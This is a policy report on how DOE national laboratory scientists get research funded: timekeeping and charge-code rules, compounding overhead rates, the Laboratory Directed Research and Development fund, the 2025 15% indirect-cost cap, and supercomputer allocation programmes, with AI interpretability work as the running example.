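The manager said he did not recall intentionally directing staff to charge for work they weren't doing. He had no budget training, and he thought his handling of the budget would count in his performance review. Sandia's management argued that he had the authority to tell staff which codes to use. The inspector general agreed, but only if he followed the laboratory's own policy, which requires the code to match the work.

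The badge office case shows that a fixed budget can create pressure to spend as well as to save, though one case from outside research can't show how often scientists mischarge their time. A research manager whose reactor project is behind its spending plan may have a similar reason to mischarge hours to it, especially if she expects the sponsor to cut next year's budget. A scientist may be more tempted to break the same rule by charging work on an unfunded idea to whichever project has money.

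The Department of Energy has also faced plainer fraud. The contractor at Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, told the government it had credible evidence that technicians had recorded hours they hadn't worked, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Timekeeping Irregularities at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Pantex Plant* (2025). Cases like this make the department unlikely to let scientists charge their time more loosely.

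### From salary to the sponsor's bill

A sponsor pays the *fully burdened cost* of a scientist's time, which is her salary plus benefits and every layer of overhead. The table lists the main layers at Berkeley Lab, as defined in the lab's *Indirect Burdens Applied to Training Fellowships and Sponsored Research Career Development Projects* (2023).

| Layer | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Organization burden | Managing the scientist's division |
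| Area burden | Managing the group of divisions above it |
| Site support | Services for the whole site, such as safety, buildings and security |
| General and administrative | Managing the laboratory as a whole |
| Institutional general plant projects | Smaller construction projects that serve the whole laboratory |
| Total cost rate | The head office of the University of California, which runs the laboratory |
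| Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) | Research that the laboratory's own staff propose |

Work for national security sponsors carries an additional charge for technical and programme oversight. If the Department of Homeland Security paid Berkeley Lab to test AI models, it would normally pay this charge on top of the others.

Berkeley Lab charges the two management burdens on wages and benefits. It charges site support on a project's costs, excluding materials and subcontracts, according to its *Site Support Expenses* (2023). A scientist's time therefore carries more overhead than a computer of the same price.

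The layers of overhead compound because a laboratory usually applies each one to a total that already includes the earlier ones. If a project has $100 of labour and the laboratory adds 10% for management, the total is $110. The laboratory then adds 20% of that $110 for the site, on the reasoning that managers use the site too. The total is $132, compared with $130 if both percentages applied only to the labour.

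Fermilab's presentation *Indirect Rate Stack* lists provisional rates for fiscal year 2020 in enough detail to work through a complete example. Suppose a scientist earns $150,000 a year and her benefits add 30.5%, a rate from fiscal year 2018. The hourly figures assume she works 1,800 hours a year, so each hour also includes part of the cost of her paid leave.

| Step | Rate added | Cost for the year | Cost per hour worked |
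|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary | | $150,000 | $83 |
| Benefits | 30.5% | $195,750 | $109 |
| Program support | 12.4% | $220,023 | $122 |
| Common site support | 42.75% | $314,083 | $174 |
| General and administrative | 18.75% | $372,973 | $207 |
| LDRD | 1.4% | $378,195 | $210 |

The four overhead rates multiply together as 1.124 × 1.4275 × 1.1875 × 1.014, or about 1.93, so overhead adds 93% to the cost of salary and benefits. An hour for which the scientist earns $83 costs the sponsor $210. Fermilab's own total is 93.21%. Its 2020 slide shows a running total of 78.04% at the site support step, but the rates up to that step compound to 71.9%. The 78.04% figure is from the 2021 slide, and the error doesn't affect the final total.

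If Fermilab had added the four percentages instead of multiplying them, the total would have been 75.3% and the bill about $343,000. Multiplying adds about $35,000 to the bill, but that doesn't mean the laboratory profits by that amount, because a laboratory that aims only to recover its costs would have to set higher percentages if it applied them to a smaller base.

Fermilab planned to change its method for 2021, shifting overhead from purchases to labour. The total overhead on labour would rise to 100.12%, bringing the bill for the same scientist to about $392,000. The overhead on materials and services, including computers, would fall from 30.05% to 5.45%. Fermilab's budget office estimated that the change would cut the cost of purchases across the laboratory by $5.4 million and raise the cost of staff by $5.8 million.

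The change saved Fermilab's accelerator test facilities about $677,000 because they buy a lot of equipment. It made four of the laboratory's five AI and machine learning budget lines more expensive, though only by a few thousand dollars each. An interpretability team that used free computing time would also cost more, since nearly all its spending would be on people.

Laboratories revise their rates every year, and comparable public figures for 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The $378,000 bill shows how the layers of charges add up, but it isn't a reliable guide to current prices.

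Some staff cost less because they are exempt from part of the overhead. Berkeley Lab doesn't charge site support on a scientist who has to work elsewhere for at least six consecutive months, has no desk at the laboratory and doesn't use its services. A scientist who spends a year at an AI company in London might qualify, but one who just prefers to work from home would not.

Berkeley Lab also exempts training fellowships from all the layers in the table. The department or an outside organisation could sponsor a fellowship for a named early-career researcher in interpretability, and would pay mainly for her wages, benefits, travel and training. The sponsor would have to choose fellows through a formal competition, and each fellow would need a mentor at the laboratory. The sponsor couldn't replace a fellow who left.

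### Whether laboratory overhead is high

Outside sponsors have little legal room to avoid overhead. Under a 1998 provision in the U.S. Code's *Activities of Department of Energy facilities*, the department must charge a sponsor its project's direct cost and associated overhead, including site-wide costs. It must also add a federal charge of up to 3% of the full cost. In the Fermilab example, the maximum charge would raise the bill from about $378,000 to $390,000. The department can waive the federal charge for small businesses, universities, nonprofits and state or local governments. A charity that funds AI safety research could therefore ask the department to waive that charge, but not the laboratory's overhead. Congress also authorised a trial of lower overhead for outside sponsors, but required it to end in 2003.

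Overhead of 93% looks high compared with a university's rate. Harrop (2025), in *New Indirect Cost (Facilities and Administrative - F&A) Rates*, gives the University of Colorado's new on-campus rate as 57.5%. With the same salary and benefits as in the Fermilab example, a scientist at Colorado would cost a sponsor about $308,000, or $70,000 less than at Fermilab.

But Colorado, like other universities, applies its rate to a different set of costs, called *modified total direct costs*. These include wages, benefits, supplies, travel and the first $50,000 of each subcontract, but not major equipment or tuition. If the scientist also needs $200,000 of supplies, the total would be about $623,000 at Colorado and about $603,000 at Fermilab, using Fermilab's planned 2021 rates of 100.12% on labour and 5.45% on purchases. Fermilab would therefore charge less for this project, even though its labour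 rate is higher than Colorado's rate.

An overhead rate is a percentage of the base, so overhead's share of the total bill is smaller than the rate. At a 50% rate, a sponsor pays 50 cents of overhead for each dollar in the base, so overhead is at most a third of the total. Universities mostly have rates between 30% and 70%, but overhead made up 22% of their research spending in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026). In the Fermilab example, the 93% rate makes overhead 48% of the cost of the scientist's time. Overhead would be a smaller share of the cost of a project that also bought equipment.

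GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed five laboratories and concluded that overhead rates cannot be compared across laboratories because contractors classify different support costs as overhead (*Additional Opportunities Exist for Reducing Laboratory Contractors' Support Costs*, 2005). One laboratory might pay for computer support through overhead, while another charges each project directly for the support it uses. The second would have a lower overhead rate, but a sponsor might pay just as much.

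The Department of Energy had tried to solve this by asking laboratories to report all their support costs, whether or not they counted them as overhead. These came to about $2.9 billion at the five laboratories in fiscal year 2004. Between 2000 and 2004, overhead rates rose at two laboratories and fell at three, while support costs as a share of total spending rose at three and fell at two. So at least one laboratory's overhead rate fell while its support costs took up a larger share of its spending. Even the new measure wasn't fully consistent, because officials disagreed about what belonged in categories such as facilities management.

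*Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Attain Partners, concluded that contractor-run federal laboratories recover more of their overhead than universities do. Two university associations commissioned the study while universities were fighting a government attempt to cut their rates. It found that universities failed to recover $6.8 billion of overhead in fiscal year 2023. That figure excludes costs that universities can't claim because a 1991 rule limits the administrative part of a university's rate to 26% of its base, a limit that laboratories and companies don't have. In a survey of research universities, actual administrative costs averaged about 35%.

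Attain Partners relied on a 1996 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for figures on all three groups, and did not try to compare their rates directly. The study covered seven universities, 13 federal laboratories and 13 companies. Overhead made up 31% of total research costs at the universities, 33% at the laboratories and 36% at the companies. These shares of total cost are more useful to compare than published rates, but the study is 30 years old and its sample is small.

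The universities had an obvious interest in the finding that the government pays them too little. Still, some of Attain Partners' evidence suggests that research at the national laboratories costs more than even a high overhead rate implies. The government pays for most national laboratory buildings in advance, so their cost mostly stays out of the overhead rate. Universities build many of their own laboratories and recover part of the cost through overhead. A sponsor comparing a national laboratory's bill with a university's would therefore miss much of what taxpayers had already spent on the national laboratory.

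Laboratory overhead is therefore high compared with a scientist's salary, but there is little evidence that it takes a much larger share of total costs than it does elsewhere. Whether a sponsor gets good value depends partly on how much the project uses the facilities and staff that overhead pays for. A team testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may need secure rooms, guards and chemical safety staff, which would be expensive to set up from scratch. An interpretability researcher studying a public model on an ordinary computer uses little of this but helps to pay for it, because the laboratory charges average rates.

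### The 15% cap on grants

In 2025, four federal agencies tried to limit overhead on university research grants to 15%. The Department of Energy announced its limit on 11 April. In May, it set limits of 15% for grants to nonprofits and companies and 10% for grants to state and local governments, according to the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert's *DOE Rescinds 15% Indirect Cost Cap*. These limits applied to grants and similar agreements, not to the laboratories' operating contracts, so they didn't change the rates in the Fermilab example.

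The limit could still have affected a laboratory's university partners. With overhead limited to 15% of the same base, the University of Colorado would have received about $225,000 for the scientist who costs $308,000 at its normal rate. It would have had to find the remaining $83,000 elsewhere or leave the project.

A federal court struck down the department's limit for universities on 30 June 2025, and the government appealed, according to COGR, an association of research institutions that co-commissioned the Attain Partners study. In the budget for fiscal year 2026, Congress then required the department to apply overhead rates as it had in fiscal year 2024 and barred it from spending money to change them. The department withdrew all its limits on 27 January 2026.

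The House Appropriations Committee has approved the same ban for fiscal year 2027. The full House had not voted on it by 10 August 2026, according to APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a summary from an association of public universities. The 15% limit is therefore not in force, but its supporters could try again if Congress dropped the ban from a later budget.

### Fewer people and fewer unplanned experiments

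Overhead and hourly charging both make exploratory research harder at a laboratory, but in different ways. Overhead reduces the size of the team. A sponsor with $1.5 million a year can pay for about four scientists at $378,000 each, but the same money would cover between seven and eight if the sponsor paid only salary and benefits.

Hourly charging would still restrict what those scientists do if Congress paid all of a laboratory's overhead separately and a project paid only for wages and benefits. The team of four could nearly double, but each member would still need a charge code for an afternoon's work on the French result, and would have none if that work fell outside every funded scope.

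An AI company also has to pay for offices, security, lawyers and managers, so its researchers cost more than their salaries. If the company funds the team centrally, these costs may limit how many people it hires, but researchers don't have to find a sponsor for each new question.

The two effects interact because overhead makes it more expensive to give people time to explore. At the Fermilab rates, a week of a scientist's time costs about $8,400, compared with $4,350 for salary and benefits alone. A sponsor could reasonably hesitate to spend that much on an idea with no promised result.

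The sponsor could still fund such ideas without changing the overhead. For example, it could set aside a tenth of a four-person team's time for unplanned experiments on the project's general subject, which would cost about $151,000 a year. The money could be spent only on work that Congress had agreed to fund, but the scientist with the puzzling French result would have a code to charge and could start on it that afternoon.

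## Using the laboratory's own research fund

A scientist can also get a charge code through her laboratory's own research fund, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (LDRD), which the laboratory finances through overhead. She doesn't need a sponsor, but the fund is fairly small and she usually has to win an internal competition for the money.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's predecessor, let the laboratories spend some money on their own ideas so that they could respond quickly to new science and keep good staff. The department set up a formal programme in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

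### A charge on every project

A laboratory raises money for its research fund by adding a percentage to the cost of nearly all its work. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order included in the laboratories' contracts, sets the rules. The laboratory calculates the size of the fund from its operating and equipment budget, including work for outside sponsors but excluding the fund itself and large construction projects. It must charge everyone the same rate, including charities.

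Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants AI testing that costs $1 million before LDRD. At Lawrence Livermore's 2025 rate of 5.92%, it would pay another $59,000 for the fund. At Argonne it would pay $28,000, and at Fermilab about $7,400. If Livermore hired Argonne to do part of the job, only Argonne would charge LDRD on that part, under the accounting rules in the Department of Energy's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022).

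The U.S. Code's *Funding for Laboratory Directed Research and Development* caps the fund at 6% for most laboratories. At the three weapons laboratories, the fund must be between 5% and 7% of the money that the department gives them for national security work, under the Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025).

The general limit was 4% in fiscal year 2000, 6% the next year, 8% from 2006 and 6% again from 2014. The increase to 8% was smaller in practice than it looks, because Congress also told the department to start charging overhead to LDRD projects and raised the limit to make room for that overhead.

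Congress has since reversed part of that change. Laboratories can no longer charge LDRD projects for general and administrative overhead, which pays for managing the laboratory as a whole, though they still charge other layers of overhead. At Fermilab's 2020 rates, a scientist who costs a sponsor $378,000 a year would cost the fund about $314,000. Managing the laboratory costs as much as before, so sponsored projects cover the share that LDRD projects used to pay.

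### Who picks the projects

Laboratory staff propose the research, and the laboratory chooses among the proposals using scientific reviewers, technical managers or both. The department wants a significant number of the selected proposals to come from individual researchers or small teams. It also expects projects to be fairly small, to usually last no more than 36 months, and to involve new science or technology relevant to its missions.

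Until August 2026, the Department of Energy had to review and agree to each project that won a laboratory's competition before work could start. The department described this requirement to Congress in March. Los Alamos alone had 443 projects in fiscal year 2025.

The new order, approved on 5 August, ended this requirement. The department's local office now authorises the laboratory's LDRD programme as a whole. At least every five years, the laboratory has to submit a plan describing how it selects projects, or sooner if it changes the process significantly. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* has listed the new order since 18 August. Replacing the old order doesn't automatically change a laboratory's contract, so other laboratories may switch later.

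The department approved the order eight days before announcing its wider revision of laboratory rules. The order removes one wait before a scientist gets a charge code for LDRD work. The time saved is uncertain because public figures on how long the department took to agree to projects are hard to find.

The department has enforced the 36-month limit fairly strictly. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2024 Report to Congress* (2024) reports that officials let five LDRD projects run longer because of pandemic delays. There were 2,649 projects that year.

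### What the money cannot pay for

A laboratory may not use LDRD to supplement a sponsor's project. Suppose a sponsor is paying for a detector of harmful English requests to a language model, and the team runs out of money two months early. The laboratory can't use LDRD to finish the detector, but it could fund a separate study of why the model refuses dangerous requests in French, provided the sponsor hadn't already paid for that too.

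An LDRD project must also be able to reach its technical goals on LDRD money alone, so a team can't use the fund for the first half of an experiment and count on a programme office to pay for the second. Cooperative agreements with companies are an exception. If an AI company let laboratory scientists study an unreleased model but contributed no cash, the laboratory could cover the scientists' time from LDRD instead of looking for a programme office to pay.

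The fund can't pay for large construction projects or for design work beyond the preliminary stage. It can pay for general-purpose equipment only if the project clearly needs it and the laboratory doesn't already have it available. A team could probably justify a computer for storing a model's internal activity, but not a general upgrade of its division's machines.

The department also requires laboratories to count all their discretionary research as LDRD. If a laboratory wanted to give every scientist an afternoon a week for unplanned experiments, it would have to pay for that time from LDRD and stay within the limit, because it couldn't create a second overhead fund.

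### Annual competitions and faster awards

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* describes several competitions that the laboratory runs under one programme. The table shows the four awards that accounted for 89% of the money. Most of the rest went to early-career staff, postdoctoral researchers and research centres.

| Award | Where the idea comes from | Usual size and length | Projects, FY2025 | Cost |
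|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Directed Research | Staff, within priorities that the laboratory publishes each year | $2 million a year for three years | 46 | $81 million |
| Exploratory Research | Staff, on ideas of their own | $350,000 a year for three years | 193 | $57 million |
| Director's Initiative | Senior leaders | One to two years | 19 | $49 million |
| Mission Foundations Research | Staff, in answer to problems the laboratory sets | 12 months, then a competition for 12 more | 24 | $12.8 million |

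A scientist with an idea that doesn't match the laboratory's priorities would normally apply for Exploratory Research, which gets a quarter of the fund. Directed Research and the Director's Initiative, the awards that follow leaders' priorities most closely, get 58%.

Within Exploratory Research, Los Alamos also offers "seedlings" of about $150,000 for 12 months to test the riskiest part of a new idea. At the Fermilab rates, that would pay for nearly half a year of a scientist's time. That amount suits an interpretability study that begins with one puzzling result, since the scientist could run dozens of short experiments before deciding whether to apply for more money.

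How quickly a laboratory awards money from its research fund matters as much as the fund's size. A scientist who has an idea just after an annual competition closes may wait most of a year for the next one. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, Los Alamos introduced rolling calls for proposals, some on a short cycle. If the laboratory decides on the short-cycle proposals within weeks, those calls could be the quickest way for its scientists to fund work on a new question.

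Livermore has an annual call too, but it can start one-year feasibility studies in the middle of the year. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview*, it spent about 1% of the programme's $177 million on 17 of these studies in fiscal year 2025, or roughly $100,000 each. It spent 38% on 20 large strategic projects, or more than $3 million each.

The internal reviews take fairly little time. Livermore's leaders spend about 3,000 hours reviewing all the laboratory's LDRD proposals, or about 12 hours for each of the 247 projects it funded in fiscal year 2025. This doesn't include the time staff spend writing proposals.

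A laboratory can't spend the whole fund on new ideas each year, because it has already promised part of it to projects in their second or third year. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, 30 of the 70 projects in fiscal year 2022 were new, according to its *LDRD 2022 Annual Report*.

### What $1 billion buys

The 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025, equal to 4.25% of the costs on which they calculate the fund. The table shows ten of the laboratories, with averages calculated from the department's figures.

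| Laboratory | LDRD rate | LDRD cost, $ million | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawrence Livermore | 5.92% | 176.8 | 247 | $716,000 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 5.90% | 8.9 | 43 | $207,000 |
| Los Alamos | 5.54% | 227.3 | 443 | $513,000 |
| Sandia | 5.48% | 265.4 | 536 | $495,000 |
| Oak Ridge | 3.07% | 65.4 | 217 | $301,000 |
| Pacific Northwest | 2.99% | 47.4 | 229 | $207,000 |
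| Idaho | 2.93% | 57.7 | 156 | $370,000 |
| Argonne | 2.84% | 34.2 | 191 | $179,000 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 2.43% | 29.3 | 121 | $242,000 |
| Fermilab | 0.74% | 3.0 | 28 | $108,000 |
| All 17 laboratories | 4.25% | 1,006.8 | 2,648 | $380,000 |

The three weapons laboratories spent two thirds of the money. The other 14 had an average rate of 2.9%, less than half the legal limit. But Princeton, which has no weapons programme, came close to the limit with a rate of 5.90%.

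The average project cost $380,000 in the year. At the reduced cost of $314,000 per scientist, that would pay for one scientist full-time and another for one day a week, with nothing left for equipment. Argonne's average would pay for a little over half a scientist. These figures are rough because they use Fermilab's 2020 rates and some projects ran for only part of the year.

The fund has grown quickly, from $527 million in fiscal year 2014 to $783 million in 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports*. From 2022 to 2025, spending rose 29%, not adjusted for inflation, while the number of projects rose only 10%. Much of the growth came from the laboratories' larger budgets. The average share of laboratory budgets going to the fund was 4.03%, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report to Congress* (2023).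 The fund grew by $135 million over the next two years, and would have grown by about $82 million even if that share had not changed.

### How well the fund replaces a sponsor

For the few scientists who win it, LDRD solves much of the sponsor problem. The researcher studying refusals wouldn't have to find a programme manager whose congressional budget line covers language models. She could ask for money to find out how refusal works, without promising a detector in month six. If the French result changed her mind, people at her own laboratory would decide whether she could change the plan, and under the new order their decision would presumably be enough.

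The laboratory's leaders have more freedom than she does. They can put millions of dollars into a subject they consider important, as Los Alamos did with a Director's Initiative project that tests AI systems and assesses their risks. Reviewers still check such a proposal, but it doesn't have to beat other proposals. This is the closest a laboratory comes to central funding. An interpretability researcher whose director shares her interest could do well, while one at a laboratory with other priorities would have to compete for the smaller awards.

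The laboratory's own research fund is too small to change how most scientists work. In a division of 100 scientists, a fund of 4.25% would pay for about four of them full-time. The division could instead give 20 people one day a week each, but they would still depend on sponsors for the other four days.

LDRD also doesn't help much when a scientist first wants to try out an idea. She needs some evidence to write a convincing proposal, but Berkeley Lab doesn't let her use management overhead to pay for a pilot experiment, even for an LDRD proposal. A seedling or feasibility study requires less evidence, but she still has to apply for one. Once she has the money, she reports her hours against a charge code like everyone else.

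In most cases, a scientist still needs a sponsor after at most three years of LDRD funding. Berkeley Lab's *LDRD Program Announces FY22 Projects* (2022) describes a two-year award for scientists within seven years of their doctorates, who are meant to turn their ideas into proposals for department funding. The award was supporting 12 of them that year. A young scientist on this award has two years to explore, but she has good reason to choose a question that a programme office will want to fund in the third year.

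The fund also shrinks when sponsors leave. If a laboratory with a 3% rate lost $100 million of sponsored work, it would lose $3 million of LDRD, or about eight average projects. It could raise the rate to make up the difference, but its remaining sponsors would pay more. LDRD therefore gives a laboratory some independence in choosing research but little protection from a fall in income.

### Patents, postdocs and a Nobel Prize

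Laboratories describe LDRD as a good way to recruit scientists and find new ideas. Los Alamos says the fund supported 63% of its postdoctoral researchers in fiscal year 2025. At Livermore, LDRD work contributed to 88 of 147 patents, about a third of copyrights (mostly for software) and 48% of recorded inventions. Idaho National Laboratory reported 43 postdocs, 61 interns and 92 publications from $40 million of LDRD projects in fiscal year 2022.

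The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern across laboratories in *The Effectiveness of Laboratory-Directed Research and Development*. It reported that LDRD provided about 6% of the three weapons laboratories' funding but led to 22% to 30% of their publications and 27% to 50% of their patents. It also calculated LDRD spending per publication at 13 laboratories and found that 11 of them spent less per paper than the national average.

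These comparisons make LDRD look more productive than it is. Much of a weapons laboratory's budget pays for maintaining warheads, guarding buildings and running old facilities, which seldom leads to patents. If only a fifth of Livermore's budget went to research that could produce a patent, LDRD would be about 30% of that research. Its 60% share of patents would then be twice its share of the research, compared with ten times its share of the total budget. That would still be a good result, but LDRD reviewers pick projects for their novelty, so they may be funding the kind of work that is easiest to patent. A patent can also count as LDRD work even if a sponsor paid for most of the later development.

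The best-known success is research on CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Berkeley Lab gave a team that included Jennifer Doudna an LDRD award to study it in 2008. Four years later, she and her colleagues published the work for which she shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Bipartisan Policy Center also points to a $484,000 project at Berkeley Lab that laid the groundwork for a $500 million energy research institute funded by the oil company BP.

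Successes like these show that LDRD can pay for important work early, but not how often it does, because the laboratories fund thousands of projects and publicise the best ones. It's also hard to know whether Doudna would have found the money elsewhere.

Some support for the fund comes from people with less reason to praise it. Glauthier and colleagues recommended strengthening it in their review for Congress. The House Appropriations Committee said in its report on the 2004 spending bill that the fund was crucial for attracting and keeping talented scientists, though it attacked how the department collected the money. These are informed judgements, but neither measures what the same money would have achieved if sponsors had kept it.

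A laboratory could run a better test with its own records. It could compare researchers whose proposals narrowly won LDRD money with those whose proposals narrowly missed, looking at what each group published, patented and got funded over the next five years. The two groups' proposals would have been about equally promising, so a large difference in results would be good evidence that the money mattered.

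### Proposals for a larger fund

The Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank, wants Congress to raise the 6% limit and encourage more laboratories to use their full allowance. Its *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) argues that no single official in Washington can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, while laboratory leaders know what their own scientists are doing. These leaders can fund an idea early, and the first results make it less risky for a sponsor to pay for further work. For example, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley Lab used LDRD to develop laboratories in which robots and AI run experiments, before the federal government created programmes for such laboratories.

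The institute also wants other agencies to copy the model. Those agencies could give flexible funding to university departments or nonprofit research centres with good research records, or support new research organisations whose leaders can move money between projects. Such an organisation might suit interpretability research better than a laboratory, since it could have the freedom of LDRD without the 36-month limit.

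Raising the limit would do little at first for most laboratories, because they charge far less than it allows. Getting them to use their existing allowance would matter more. If the 14 laboratories without large weapons programmes had all charged 6% in fiscal year 2025, they would have collected about $368 million more, roughly doubling their funds.

But this money would come out of sponsors' existing project budgets. Suppose a sponsor has a fixed budget of $1.5 million for a four-person team at Argonne. If Argonne raised the rate it charges for its research fund from 2.84% to 6%, the sponsor would lose about $43,500 of work, or around five weeks of one scientist's time. The change would help science only if Argonne's leaders spent the $43,500 on better research than the sponsor's team would have done with it.

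The Bipartisan Policy Center also argued for expanding the fund. It noted that a 2017 draft energy bill would have left overhead out of the spending limit, letting laboratories spend more on the research itself. Congress has since done part of this by barring general and administrative charges on LDRD projects. Without that charge, the same fund buys almost 19% more of a scientist's time at the Fermilab rates.

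### Paying for research that someone else chose

Sponsors have a fair complaint that they are paying for research they didn't ask for. The House Appropriations Committee made this argument in 2000, when it called LDRD a tax on the laboratories' operating money and objected that the fund was protected while every other programme had to compete. The committee wanted the department to request LDRD money openly, as a separate line in each budget account, but Congress settled for a yearly financial report.

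A separate budget line would have let Congress see and debate the cost. It would also have exposed the fund to late budgets and limits on moving money between purposes. LDRD now partly protects laboratory scientists from both.

The committee returned to the subject in its report on the 2004 bill, objecting that laboratory directors could mix defence and civilian money, which Congress normally keeps apart. It was also unhappy with how the department obtained consent from other agencies. An agency that hired a laboratory had to sign a statement accepting that LDRD benefited it and was consistent with the laws that provided its money. The committee's investigators found that only just over half of these agencies could reliably confirm the legal part. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

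The department still relies on a version of this consent. It tells each federal sponsor how much of a project's funding will go to LDRD, and treats the sponsor's decision to fund the project as agreement that LDRD is useful to the sponsor. Outside sponsors contributed an estimated $174 million in fiscal year 2025, based on applying each laboratory's rate to its outside work. Sandia's customers, mainly the Department of Defense, paid about $77 million of that.

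As a partial safeguard, each laboratory sorts its LDRD projects by their relevance to defence, civilian and homeland security work, and checks that each group of sponsors gets at least as much relevant research as it paid for. Congress has set a stricter rule for the Department of Homeland Security, whose money can pay only for LDRD that supports its missions. But the relevance test may not be hard to pass, because one project can be relevant to all three groups. For example, a study of how attackers tamper with AI models could easily qualify for each of them.

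Sponsors get some benefit from paying into LDRD. An agency that wants a laboratory to test a language model next year will benefit if LDRD paid a scientist to learn how to do it this year. This is a fairly convincing argument for charging an agency that regularly returns with new problems. It is weaker for a charity that pays the same percentage but wants one study of an AI system and may never hire the laboratory again.

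Laboratories could also make LDRD more useful for exploratory work without charging sponsors more. If Livermore raised the share of its fund spent on feasibility studies from 1% to 5%, it could start about 85 a year instead of 17, at their present average size. It would have to give up two of its 20 large strategic projects, or the equivalent, to pay for the additional studies.

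## Getting time on a supercomputer

A laboratory scientist with a charge code may still have no computer large enough for her experiment. Many projects share the Department of Energy's supercomputers, and a project's budget doesn't normally include time on them. She has to apply separately for a *computing allocation*, a grant of time on one of these machines.

The department measures allocations in *node-hours*. A supercomputer consists of thousands of linked computers called nodes, and a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. The number of GPUs in each node matters most for AI work, because these chips do most of the calculation in training and running a model. Each node of Aurora, Argonne's largest machine, has six GPUs.

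### Two applications for one project

The Department of Energy's computing research programme runs the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which awards supercomputer time but no money. Applicants must already have funding from another source for the whole period of the award, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. A team that wants three years of computing therefore needs three years of staff funding, although the department often funds projects one year at a time.

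An ALCC applicant also has to name a programme manager or sponsor, and the department warns that a proposal without that person's input won't be competitive. This could be a problem for a scientist whose work is paid for by her laboratory's own research fund, since she has no outside sponsor to support her request.

INCITE, the department's largest allocation programme, considers proposals regardless of who funds them, so a team could win a million node-hours without the money to pay anyone to use them. It is probably more common for a team to have research money but no computer time. For example, the first Genesis Mission teams won their research money on 22 July 2026, but applications had closed in January for ALCC and in June for INCITE. Unless the department arranged time for them separately, teams that hadn't already applied had to use smaller programmes that take requests all year.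 The next ALCC awards will start in July 2027, too late for a nine-month project that began in August 2026.

Researchers who publish their results generally pay nothing for their computing time. INCITE charges the full cost to users who want to keep their results proprietary. ALCC rejects projects that need a fully proprietary agreement, but lets companies keep some of the work private if they release a meaningful set of results.

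INCITE's call for proposals says that using proprietary software or data doesn't by itself make a project proprietary. An AI company could therefore give laboratory scientists an unreleased model to study, and the computing hours would still be free if the results were public. But many companies would presumably refuse, because they would have to put the model on a shared machine whose operators say they can't guarantee zero risk to the data.

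### The main routes in 2026

| Route | Size | Main application period | Decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 8 April to 15 June 2026 | November 2026 | One to three years, from January 2027 |
| ALCC | Up to 2 million node-hours on the largest machines | 17 November 2025 to 26 January 2026 | By 29 May 2026 | One year from July 2026, renewable up to three |
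| Directors' discretionary time | Generally small | All year | No annual date | Usually up to a year |
| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | Small to medium | 11 August to 6 October 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 21 January 2026 to 19 January 2027 |

The Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) programme allocates up to 60% of the time on Aurora and on Oak Ridge's Frontier. Outside scientists judge the research, and specialists at the two facilities judge whether the team can use the machine well. Applicants must set milestones, justify the hours they request and show why a smaller computer wouldn't do. INCITE suggests other programmes for most requests below a fifth of its average award.

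Applicants have a good chance of success by the standards of research funding. INCITE accepted 75 of 143 proposals for 2026 (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility [OLCF], 2026). This is a success rate of 52%, though teams without a suitable code probably don't apply. The programme also sets aside 10% of its time for scientists within ten years of their doctorates, and made 14 such awards.

OLCF's *INCITE 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) set a deadline of 16 June 2025 for teams seeking supercomputer time in 2026. INCITE named the winners 154 days later, on 17 November, and their time began in January. If the calendar stays the same, a scientist who has an idea the day after the June 2026 deadline can't use INCITE time for it until January 2028, about 18 months later.

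ALCC accepts smaller projects and emphasizes risky research more. It allocates 10% to 30% of the time on each machine, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. In 2025, it awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (DOE, *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time*, 2025), an average of about 680,000 each. The 2026 applicants waited up to 123 days after the deadline for a decision and another month for their time to start.

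An ALCC applicant has to describe her planned runs, the number of nodes and hours each needs, and how she tested those estimates, though she doesn't have to show that her code runs efficiently on thousands of nodes. The DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* allows 15 pages for the research plan and asks for a table of milestones. A scientist who expects to choose each day's experiment based on the previous day's result can write such a plan, but she will have to guess at much of it.

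The director of each computing facility can give small allocations of discretionary time to teams that want to test and develop their code, or whose work advances the facility's goals. INCITE encourages applicants to use this time to collect the performance data they need for a full proposal. For an interpretability team working on small models, a discretionary award might provide all the computing it needs.

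The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Berkeley Lab, allocates most of its computing time once a year. Projects in the main category must support the mission of the Office of Science. Each of that office's research programmes has its own pool of hours, according to NERSC's *ERCAP 2026*, so an interpretability researcher again needs a programme that covers her subject. She also has to show that her code is ready for GPUs. NERSC's main machine, Perlmutter, has four Nvidia A100 GPUs in each GPU node.

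NERSC accepts requests after the main round for as long as it has computing time left. In 2025, it stopped accepting new projects on 1 November, more than two months before the allocation year ended. It also held a special call for AI projects in 2026, offering up to 10,000 GPU node-hours per project and more to teams that could use them well. NERSC staff would help winners run their code but generally wouldn't help develop models.

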